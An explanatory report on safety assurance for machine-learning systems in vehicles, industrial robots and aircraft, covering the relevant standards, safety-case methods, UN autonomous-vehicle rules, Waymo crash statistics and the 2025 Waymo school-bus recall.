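Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies the AI specification to an example network that detects stop signs. The vehicle's safety analysis limits how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and engineers use the number of signs on the route to convert this limit into a probability per sign. Because the camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, they then convert the limit into a requirement for individual frames. The network must detect the sign in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. Another requirement limits false detections.

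The engineers translate these requirements into a score calculated from test images. They choose mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for missed signs, false detections and badly placed outlines. The network must score at least 0.90 across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

The next requirements cover the data. The example uses about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, collected in Germany for a car that will drive in Britain. The team removes signs that British roads do not have, merges rare wildlife warnings into one type, and trains the people who draw the outlines. It adds artificial fog, glare and rain where real examples are scarce. After training many candidate networks, the engineers select the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections and record their reasons.

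People who took no part in development prepare the final test images, including hard combinations such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. The selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. Each step produces a document, so an assessor can trace the limit on missed signs to the images that trained the network.

The chain is useful, but some of its steps are weak. For example, a network that detects stop signs in 95% of frames may still miss some signs entirely. Suppose the car passes 500 stop signs in 1,000 miles. If the missed 5% of frames are spread evenly across the signs, the car detects every sign in nearly every frame. If they all show the same signs, such as those behind overgrown hedges, the car may never detect 25 of the 500. To rule out the second case, the engineers have to test whole approaches to signs as well as separate frames.

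The data also cannot cover every combination of conditions. The listed levels give 1,728 combinations, and showing each of the 43 types of sign in every combination would take about 74,000 images, more than the data contain. Some combinations cannot occur in reality, and artificial images can fill others, but the evidence then depends on how closely artificial fog, for example, resembles real fog.

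Hawkins does not present the detector as safe by itself. The engineers have to report its known weaknesses to the people responsible for the whole vehicle, who can compensate with other information, such as the car's location.

### Robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 largely drops the blanket requirement of performance level d for an industrial robot's safety functions. As IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, an annex now gives a default level for almost every function a robot installation might need:

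| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | c, or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | d, or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 mm per second | d, or SIL 2 |

The emergency stop probably has the lower level because a person presses it as a last resort, whereas the protective stop works automatically and people rely on it every day. Designers may depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are a separate class and usually need only level b.

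The contents list of BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the part on the robot itself, includes no clause on AI. A learned policy may therefore move the arm as long as the safety functions around it meet their required levels. If the designer wants a camera network to trigger the protective stop, the network becomes part of a level d function, and the designer has to justify it under the general functional safety standards. In practice, this favours a conventional monitor. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult.

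Existing standards leave a gap for humanoid robots. BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It was at the committee draft stage in mid-2026, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

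The draft covers robots on legs or wheels that could become unstable without power, again only where the public has no free access. It excludes household robots and those that an operator steers continuously. A separate part will cover installing the robots at a workplace. Oitzman (2025), in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards*, reports that the head of the study group expected standards for humanoids to take another 18 to 36 months, which would put them between March 2027 and September 2028.

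### Self-learning safety functions in EU law

Standards are voluntary in principle, but in the EU a robot that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. The 2025 robot standards became harmonised under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to replace that directive on 20 January 2027.

Under the Regulation, manufacturers can assess the safety of most machines themselves. But an outside assessor approved by a member state must help assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves, fully or partly, through machine learning, and any such system built into a machine to perform a safety function. The law therefore requires independent assessment in these cases whatever the SIL.

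The Regulation also limits what a self-evolving control system may do. The system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards from any foreseeable change in the machine's behaviour. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The Regulation does not set a maximum failure rate.

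The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that continues to learn in a customer's factory. Most networks in robots stop learning before sale, and lawyers can argue either that such a network no longer evolves or that its behaviour evolved during training. On the first reading, a manufacturer could use such a network to detect people without the outside assessment, although on the day of sale it may have the same blind spots as one that keeps learning. Continued learning adds another problem because, as ISO/IEC observes, the component's behaviour moves steadily away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

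### Aircraft

DO-178C grades airborne software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where it could be catastrophic. Level D has 26 objectives and level A has 71, and at level A someone other than the item's developer has to check 30 of them. Developers have to trace every requirement to code and tests, and trace the code back to a requirement. Level A also requires the strictest test coverage in the IEC 61508 table, where the tests have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

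The European aviation regulator, EASA, has developed an addition called learning assurance for machine learning. Its 2024 guidance covers models that finish learning before installation and that assist or work with people, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Applicants must define and check the data, control the training, and give evidence that the model will perform on new inputs as it did in tests. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into formal specifications. The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE have been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019.

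The car industry's ISO/PAS 8800 may help, since Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) consider most of its technical content useful in aviation and elsewhere (*Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*).

### Does a careful process produce a low failure rate?

The exchange rests on the belief that software from a stricter process fails less often. This is reasonable, because reviews and tests find faults that engineers can remove before release. But although the limit for SIL 3 is ten times as strict as for SIL 2, IEC 61508 contains no data showing that the extra techniques for SIL 3 make software fail ten times less often.

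Aviation provides the most encouraging evidence. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and accidents in which the software departed from its specification are extremely rare. But their makers also use redundant computers, employ experienced teams, train pilots to deal with failures and learn from thorough accident investigations, so the record cannot show how much of the safety comes from the software process.

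Checking code against its requirements does not catch errors in the requirements themselves. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the software that pushed the nose down did largely what its specification required. The specification was wrong because it let the software act on a single sensor, which gave false readings. This limitation also matters for learned components, because their requirements are usually incomplete.

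Researchers could test the belief more directly by pooling service records. If 300 products developed to SIL 3 had each run for 100,000 hours without a dangerous software failure, their combined 30 million hours would support an average rate below the SIL 3 limit at 95% confidence. Manufacturers would have to report every failure, but they have little commercial reason to do so. The average could also hide a bad product, because one that failed 30 times as often as the limit allows would still have a 74% chance of running for 100,000 hours without a failure.

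IEC 61508 lets a developer use a product's service history as evidence, which it calls "proven in use". According to IEC, the new edition revises the annex on this with new explanations and examples. The service history would have to start again each time a developer retrained a network.

### One photograph runs all the code

Two of the most important checks on ordinary software reveal little about a trained network. One of them, code coverage, shows whether the tests ran every part of a program. This matters in ordinary code because a rare situation often has its own branch, and an untested branch may contain a mistake. A typical image network has no separate branch for cyclists or trailers. It performs the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single photograph of an empty road can run practically all its code. The developer could report 100% coverage without having tested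 a picture of a cyclist.

A more demanding measure counts the patterns of active units in the network, but it is impractical. If each unit is either on or off, a small network with 64 units has up to $2^{64}$ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Testing one input for each pattern would take about 585,000 years at a million tests a second. Many patterns can never occur, but a large network has far more units. A correct answer for one input also doesn't guarantee correct answers for other inputs with the same pattern.

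Traceability, the ability to follow each requirement to the code that fulfils it, has a similar weakness. A reviewer can read the few lines that set the minimum distance in a robot's monitor, but in a network, "give way to cyclists" can be traced only to millions of numbers taken together. In ordinary software, reviewers can also trace in reverse to find code that fulfils no requirement. They cannot do this if a network has learned to brake for pictures of cyclists on the sides of buses, because no separate piece of code produces that behaviour.

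Defenders of the standards accept much of this. Like McDermid and colleagues, they want to add to the established processes rather than replace them. One addition is to trace requirements to data instead of code, as in the stop-sign example, and to measure coverage by weather, lighting and other conditions. Another, for small networks, is the kind of mathematical analysis that Corsi and colleagues used. A disciplined process can also catch mistakes that make a test result meaningless, such as using the same photographs for training and testing.

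These are improvements over code coverage, though their effect on the failure rate is unknown. In *Safety under uncertainty*, Burton (2024) calls for work on how much popular machine learning metrics contribute to a rigorous safety argument. Coverage also depends on which conditions are listed. The list for the stop-sign detector includes fog, glare and damaged signs, but not a handheld sign that a road worker turns as the car approaches. A team could follow every step, document its work well and satisfy an independent assessor, and the car might still drive past the worker's sign without stopping.

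## Writing and judging the safety case

A developer who cannot measure every failure rate still has to explain to an assessor why the machine is safe enough. This explanation, called a safety case, combines the targets, test results, design, and development records into one argument. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products, defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the idea to British rules of the 1980s, which required chemical sites to explain in writing how they controlled their hazards.

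### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this car is safe enough to carry passengers in this city without a driver". No test can show this directly, so the developer divides it into sub-claims, and divides those again until evidence can support each one. One sub-claim might be that the car remains stopped for a school bus that is loading. (American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign while children get on or off, and other traffic generally has to wait.)

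Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for Britain's defence science laboratory, describe several standard steps from one claim to the next. One is to make a vague claim precise. Suppose each of the 2,000 cars in the invented fleet meets a loading bus once every nine days of a 180-day school year, which makes 40,000 meetings a year. Suppose also that one failure in 1,000 seriously injures a child, and that the city will tolerate one such injury in 100 years. The formula for the highest acceptable failure probability then gives

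$$p = \frac{H}{Nq} = \frac{0.01}{40{,}000 \times 0.001} = \frac{1}{4{,}000}$$

The precise claim is that the car fails to remain stopped in fewer than one meeting in 4,000.

Another step is substitution, in which the developer replaces a claim about one thing, such as a real bus, with a claim about something equivalent, such as a simulated bus. Each step needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. In this example, the side claim would be that the simulated bus fails in the same situations as the real one. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their templates to save space, but an actual safety case has to include them.

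A claim the developer states without support is an assumption. One injury per 1,000 failures, for example, is an assumption unless someone has evidence for it. If that figure is too low, the limit is too loose.

Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions. The tree helps readers find unsupported claims, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is good. The evidence usually makes the conclusion more likely without proving it.

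A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, and there are two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, such as a video of the car driving past a loading bus. An undercutting defeater removes a reason for believing the claim, which may still be true. For example, the engineers may have tested with only one bus, which had new and unusually bright lights. The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, weaken the claim, or leave the defeater open and say so.

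Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, in which someone argues that the claim is false. For the school bus, that person might ask what the car does after waiting three minutes, when a second bus is hidden behind the first, or when a remote assistant tells it to go.

### UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083

UL 4600 requires a safety case and lists many topics for the developer to consider in it. These include risk analysis, testing, the qualification of software tools and data integrity, according to *Autonomous Vehicles*, a page from the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement. The developer must also work out how each change to the system affects the case, obtain an independent assessment, and monitor safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim in the case may no longer be true.

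UL 4600 leaves the hardest decisions to the developer. It sets no maximum failure rate or minimum test mileage and prescribes no sensors or software. One developer could set the school bus limit at one failure in 4,000 encounters and another at one in 400. An assessor can ask both to justify their figures, but the standard does not specify which is right. Compliance is voluntary in the United States.

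Wagner and Carlan work for Edge Case Research, which helps developers build safety cases and has experience writing UL 4600. Their template has three main branches: the organisation manages safety well, the design is safe, and the organisation deals with hazards that appear in operation. Since developers cannot prove before release that a car will cause less harm than human drivers, Wagner and Carlan base the decision to release on testing, rigorous engineering, safety culture and feedback from service. They warn developers not to set low initial targets on the promise that later updates will fix the bugs. Their position on proof is realistic for deaths, but it is a poor reason to leave a failure rate unmeasured when the relevant situations, such as encounters with school buses, are common enough to count.

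ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving, with risk criteria and validation metrics. UL 4600 concentrates on the safety argument and the evidence for it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) recommends using the two together. For the school bus, a developer would use ISO/TS 5083 to plan the design and tests, then UL 4600 to check for missing steps between the test results and the claim.

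### AMLAS, stage by stage

Neither standard explains in detail how to write the part of the safety case that covers a trained network. The University of York's method for this is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, which run alongside development. Each stage produces evidence that engineers insert into a ready-made argument template.

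Their example is a road sign detector. The stages resemble those of the ISO/PAS 8800 stop-sign example, whose author also worked on AMLAS. The table shows the stages for a network for recognising school buses that are loading passengers. Suppose the engineers allot half of the car's permitted failures to this network, so it may miss one bus in 8,000.

| Stage | Work on the school bus network | Evidence |
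|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the car needs from the network, and where | Descriptions of the car, its surroundings and the network's role; safety requirements for the network |
| 2. Requirements | Turn "recognise the bus" into measurable performance, including in rain and low sun | Requirements for the network; a review of whether they match the original ones |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and label images for training, development tests and final tests | Data requirements; a log of how the team obtained the images; checks of the images against the requirements |
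| 4. Learning | Train and compare candidate networks | A log of design choices and reasons; results of the development tests |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen network on images its developers have not used | Results for each requirement; a log showing that the test was independent |
| 6. Deployment | Install the network and test it within the car | Results of tests on the whole system; a log of the network's errors and how the car handles them |

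Scoping comes first because the danger of an error depends on what the car does as a result. Paterson and colleagues point out that a car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction at speed. If a detector recognises a sign but puts it in the wrong place, the car may stop on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

Engineers may have to return to earlier stages because of what they find in later ones. If the network fails in low sun at stage 5, for example, they may have to tighten the requirements from stage 2 and collect more images under stage 3.

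By the $3/p$ rule, a developer who claims at most one miss in 8,000 buses needs 24,000 independent approaches without a miss at stage 5. A developer with recordings of 2,000 approaches can support a claim of only one miss in 667, even if the system missed none. Following AMLAS does not make up the shortfall of 22,000 approaches, but it puts the requirement and the result in the same argument, where an assessor can compare them.

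The method is for networks that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, and Paterson and colleagues place large language models outside its main focus. It is also hard to apply to a car that uses one network for everything from camera images to steering, because such a car has no separate bus detector.

### The car remains stopped for a loading school bus

Suppose the developer's evidence for the limit of one failure in 4,000 meetings is as follows:

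| Evidence | Result | Supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Track tests with a real bus | 400 meetings, no failures | The car fails less than once in 133 meetings like these |
| Recorded approaches | 2,000 approaches, no misses | The network misses fewer than one bus in 667 |
| Public service | 30 million miles, no reported failures | Unknown |

The service record may be weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody counted how many loading buses the cars met. If the cars drove all 30 million miles on school days, they would have met about 13,000 at the assumed rate, and 12,000 without a failure would be enough. If they drove mostly at night and in the summer holidays, they may have met only 300, and 300 without a failure would support a claim of no more than one failure in 100.

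Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator NHTSA that crash counts cannot be used to evaluate safety without exposure data, such as the miles travelled. Evaluating this behaviour also requires counting how often the vehicle meets a loading bus, because those are the only times the behaviour is needed.

Failures may also have gone unreported, because the car will not log a bus it never recognised and the bus driver may not complain. Robotaxis have driven past school buses that were loading. The developer therefore needs a way to count failures that does not depend on the car's perception. It could match the cars' positions with location data from the school buses and have people review the recordings of each encounter.

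An honest entry in the safety case would look something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car fails to remain stopped in fewer than one in 4,000 meetings with a loading bus |
| Status | Not supported; the track tests support one in 133 |
| Open defeater | Nobody counted the buses met in service or checked that failures would come to light |
| Open defeater | Every track test lasted under a minute, but loading a wheelchair can take several |
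| Assumptions | One failure in 1,000 seriously injures a child; the track tests resemble real meetings |
| Restriction | The cars stay off school bus routes at loading times |
| Condition for lifting it | 12,000 counted meetings without a failure, on the software then in use |

The restriction works by reducing the number of demands. If the car fails once in 133 meetings, the fleet can have about 1,333 meetings a year without exceeding the tolerance of one serious injury in 100 years. The expected number is 40,000 a year, so the restriction has to prevent about 97% of them. With that reduction, the track tests are sufficient if they resemble real meetings, so the developer first has to repeat them with longer stops.

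The operator also needs evidence that the restriction works, because buses run late and take children on trips. If the operator counts more than 37 meetings in a school week, the restriction is not working well enough.

The developer can collect the missing evidence fairly quickly. If 20 test cars with trained safety drivers each meet 30 loading buses a day, they will reach 12,000 meetings in 20 school days. The meetings have to vary enough to count as separate trials, and any meeting where the safety driver has to step in counts as a failure.

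### The UN rules of June 2026

The rules that the UN vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 also centre on the safety case. They consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because countries belong to different treaties. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

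The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities it uses to control safety from development until after the vehicles enter service. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft technical regulation, reports that this system needs periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Under the draft, manufacturers must show that their simulation tools are credible and that they understand their limits. Authorities can examine the test methods and ask for demonstrations or further tests. They would have good reason to do so if, for example, a developer had simulated 50,000 school buses without checking any of the results against a real bus.

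After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles, report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Each vehicle must also record safety-related data. Sandhu and colleagues add that the rules assume the software does not change its driving behaviour by learning in the vehicle.

There is no single pass mark for a safety case. In meeting notes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests and pass/fail criteria. The performance requirements that Sidley quotes from the draft are qualitative, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". No finite test can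 show that a system will never cause a collision, so authorities have to decide how much evidence is enough.

A slow shuttle and a motorway lorry face different hazards, so a numerical pass mark that suited one could be meaningless for the other. But without a common mark, two authorities may accept very different amounts of evidence for the same claim. Countries that apply Regulation No. 185 recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the most lenient authority.

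Guidance could reduce the differences, although it adds no obligations. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed an explanation of what counts as "sufficient" testing of a car's fallback response. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the revised wording no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Another Commission proposal encourages manufacturers to use calculations to explain the number of test participants. The drafters finished a fuller guidance document in November.

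Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives parties to the 1958 vehicle agreement six months to object. They include the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027, later than UN News expected in June, when it reported that the rules would take effect in about a month. The regulation will bind all parties except those that object or give notice that they will not apply it.

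The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, so Global Technical Regulation No. 26 does not bind manufacturers in any of these countries until that country puts it into national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each party is expected to begin that process, and to explain in writing if it cannot adopt the rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. China has published its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

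The rules may need changes for cars in which a single AI model does all the driving. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the drafting group examine such systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan was concerned that it is hard to see how the model decides and to reproduce its behaviour, and that it may be impossible to find the cause of an accident. Each of these problems makes a safety case harder to write, because the developer has fewer intermediate claims to test.

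### A reviewer's checklist

A safety case can run to thousands of pages, and a reviewer can rarely repeat the tests. It is often more useful to choose a few dangerous behaviours and follow each claim down to the original test records. These questions expose the most common weaknesses:

- Which software version did the engineers test? If it is older than the one awaiting release, the case needs an argument that the changes could not affect the behaviour.
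- How many demands are behind each count of failures, and would anyone have noticed a failure?
- What does the argument assume without listing it? Typical examples are that the sensors are clean, that maps are current and that a remote assistant answers within seconds.
- Who tried to prove the claim false? If the case contains no failed tests and no open defeaters, the authors probably looked only for confirmation.
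- Did the developer fix the pass mark before seeing the results?
- Do the tests match the operating domain, including its rare conditions?
- Has anyone compared the simulator with reality for this behaviour?
- Does the argument multiply the failure rates of two parts as if they failed independently?
- Is evidence about one part standing in for evidence about the whole car? A network can recognise every bus while the planning software still moves off too early.
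- Can the operator enforce each restriction, and how would it learn of a breach?
- Do the risks of all the separate behaviours add up to less than the total limit?

A bad answer shows that the claim has less support than the developer thought, not that the car is dangerous. The reviewer should then ask for a weaker claim, a restriction or more evidence.

### When a safety case is only paperwork

The people who write a safety case usually want the machine to pass, and they choose the evidence. They can produce a large document that nobody uses to find hazards. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The people who prepared its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, partly because the type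 had flown for over 30 years. They had also left many of the hazards unresolved.

Consumer Reports similarly warns that, without independent evaluation, a safety case for a driverless car could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, mostly investigates afterwards. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA or outside experts to check the manufacturers' claims. This is sensible, but the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, who endorsed it. An assessor needs access to the raw data, enough time to examine them and the freedom to refuse approval without losing the next contract.

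Defeaters address the authors' bias more directly, because the authors must write down what could be wrong. Authors can still choose objections that are easy to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops where outside experts from the United States and Germany joined British defence staff to look for defeaters. A developer could do the same and let the outsiders decide when an answer is good enough.

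Measured indicators are harder to satisfy with documents because they rely on data from the road. Wagner and Carlan attach indicators to the claims in their template. If an indicator is breached, the operator should investigate and possibly ground the fleet. Some indicators, such as crashes and traffic violations, measure harm or rule-breaking directly, while others, such as sensor faults and perception errors, give earlier warning. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that there is too little data at release to have much confidence in any of the indicators.

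An early-warning indicator also has to predict the harm in question. The European Commission presented a test of several indicators on recordings of human driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best result reported by GlobalAutoRegs was for the distance to the vehicle ahead, which would rank a crash as riskier than a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But if a car drives past a loading school bus on an otherwise empty road, there is no vehicle close ahead, so this indicator would show nothing unusual. The operator needs a separate indicator, the number of failures per loading bus met, which requires counting those buses.

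## Checking the claim in service: robotaxi crash records and the school bus failures

Once driverless cars carry the public, people can check the claims in the safety case against what happens on the road. The best-documented fleet belongs to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. There is good evidence that its cars crash far less often than human drivers, and also that they have repeatedly driven past school buses that were loading children. These findings are compatible because nobody has reported a collision in any of the school bus incidents.

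### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. In about 50 million miles, the Waymo cars had 64 crashes of the kind that people usually report to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas and years had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The comparison excludes freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

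The hardest part was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report almost any contact, including a scraped undercarriage, while people leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted the doubtful cases against Waymo:

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles |
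|---|---|---|
| All Waymo reports from driverless operation on public roads | 372 | 7.4 |
| Reports judged reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 |
| Reports judged clearly reportable | 25 | 0.5 |
| Human drivers' police-reported crashes | 900,509 | 4.06 |

Depending on the definition, the same cars look almost twice as bad as human drivers or eight times as good. The middle figure is the fairest, and only a very large error would reverse its result. Either the researchers would have had to wrongly reject about 140 of the 308 reports they excluded, or Waymo, which supplied the mileage, would have had to overstate it threefold.

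The results vary between cities:

| City | Waymo crashes | All crashes, compared with human drivers | Injury crashes, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 71% lower | 77% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3% higher | No Waymo injury crashes |

Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that San Francisco's smaller improvement may reflect inconsistent police reporting. The injury data support this, because people report injuries more consistently than dents, and San Francisco's injury results are similar to those in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Austin's two crashes are compatible with a rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

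Streetsblog USA also considers the average human driver far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the human figures include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a service "safe". But a stricter benchmark would probably not reverse the result. In the earlier invented example, careful drivers injured people at 74% of the average rate. If careful drivers also crashed at 74% of the average rate, Waymo's crash rate would still be less than half of theirs.

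A more serious problem is that Waymo and the human drivers may have driven on different kinds of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo also drove a larger share of its miles on slow streets, part of its advantage comes from where it drove. Nobody has published the mileage by speed limit that would settle this.

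### What the miles support for injuries and deaths

The evidence on injuries is strong. Teoh and colleagues counted 14 Waymo crashes with a nonfatal injury, a rate 81% below that of human drivers, with an interval from 68% to 89%. In another seven crashes, the severity of any injury was unknown. Even if all seven had injured someone, Waymo's rate would have been about 72% below the human rate.

Some of this difference arises because the cars are often empty. Of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed, 31 had nobody on board, so there was no occupant to injure. This benefits the public, but it does not protect a cyclist whom the car hits, and it does not show that the software drives better.

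Waymo's own figures cover more miles. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes (707 fewer) than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries (47 fewer). The serious-injury figures imply that Waymo had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50. If the benchmark is right, a count that small is compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from 82% to 99%.

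Teoh and colleagues found only three Waymo crashes involving cyclists. The rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the interval runs from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer crashes that injured a cyclist than human drivers would have had, or about nine instead of 57. These newer figures are good evidence about cyclists in general, but if only one cyclist in 10,000 tows a trailer, they provide almost no evidence about those who do.

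Deaths are much harder to assess. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so at their rate we would expect about one in the 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had none, but a fleet as dangerous as the human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. By the $3/p$ rule, showing that the cars are no worse than the human drivers would take 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

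A Waymo was involved in a fatal crash before the fleet had driven that far. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo was not at fault, but a fair count has to include the crash because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault. With one fatal crash, the required distance rises to about 215 million miles. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, so it has probably driven far enough by now. The claim still depends on a full count of later fatal crashes, and even then, the mileage would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver.

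### Tesla's figures

Tesla also publishes crash figures for its Autopilot system, but a human supervises the car throughout, so the figures measure the driver and the software together. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2024, the company gave one crash per 7.08 million miles for drivers using Autopilot, compared with an American average of one per 670,000 miles. This difference does not show that the software alone is ten times as safe as a human driver.

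The comparison also uses two different definitions of a crash. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, while the American average included much milder ones. The cars in the Waymo reports had 372 reported contacts but only 14 crashes with a known injury, so the choice of which crashes to count can greatly change the total.

Critics also object that people used Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose human drivers crash once per 500,000 miles in town and once per two million on motorways, and drive half their miles on each. They then average one crash per 800,000 miles. A system used only on motorways, and exactly as safe there as a human driver, would seem 2.5 times as safe as human drivers overall.

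Correcting for this requires mileage by type of road and by who was driving. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), American companies have to report crashes but not miles. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. The other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### The software release behind the school bus failures

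On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo car came out of a side street towards a school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

A news report about the incident led the road safety regulator NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only this case, but NHTSA thought similar ones had probably happened already, given how many miles the cars were driving.

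The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from the cameras on its buses. The district's bus drivers had not reported any such incidents, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, cites the 19 incidents that the recordings had revealed by 24 November. In one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's schools recorded six incidents.

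In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The cars had long had a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on to clear the road.

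The old feature had caused no such trouble until a change elsewhere in the software, so an engineer who reviewed only the school bus code might have found nothing wrong. Waymo's first 100 million miles could not have revealed the fault either, because they came before the release. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman likewise objects to relying on total miles, because the cars drove most of them with different software.

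Waymo installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November and said its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the incidents continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Austin had issued its 20th citation by 1 December. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

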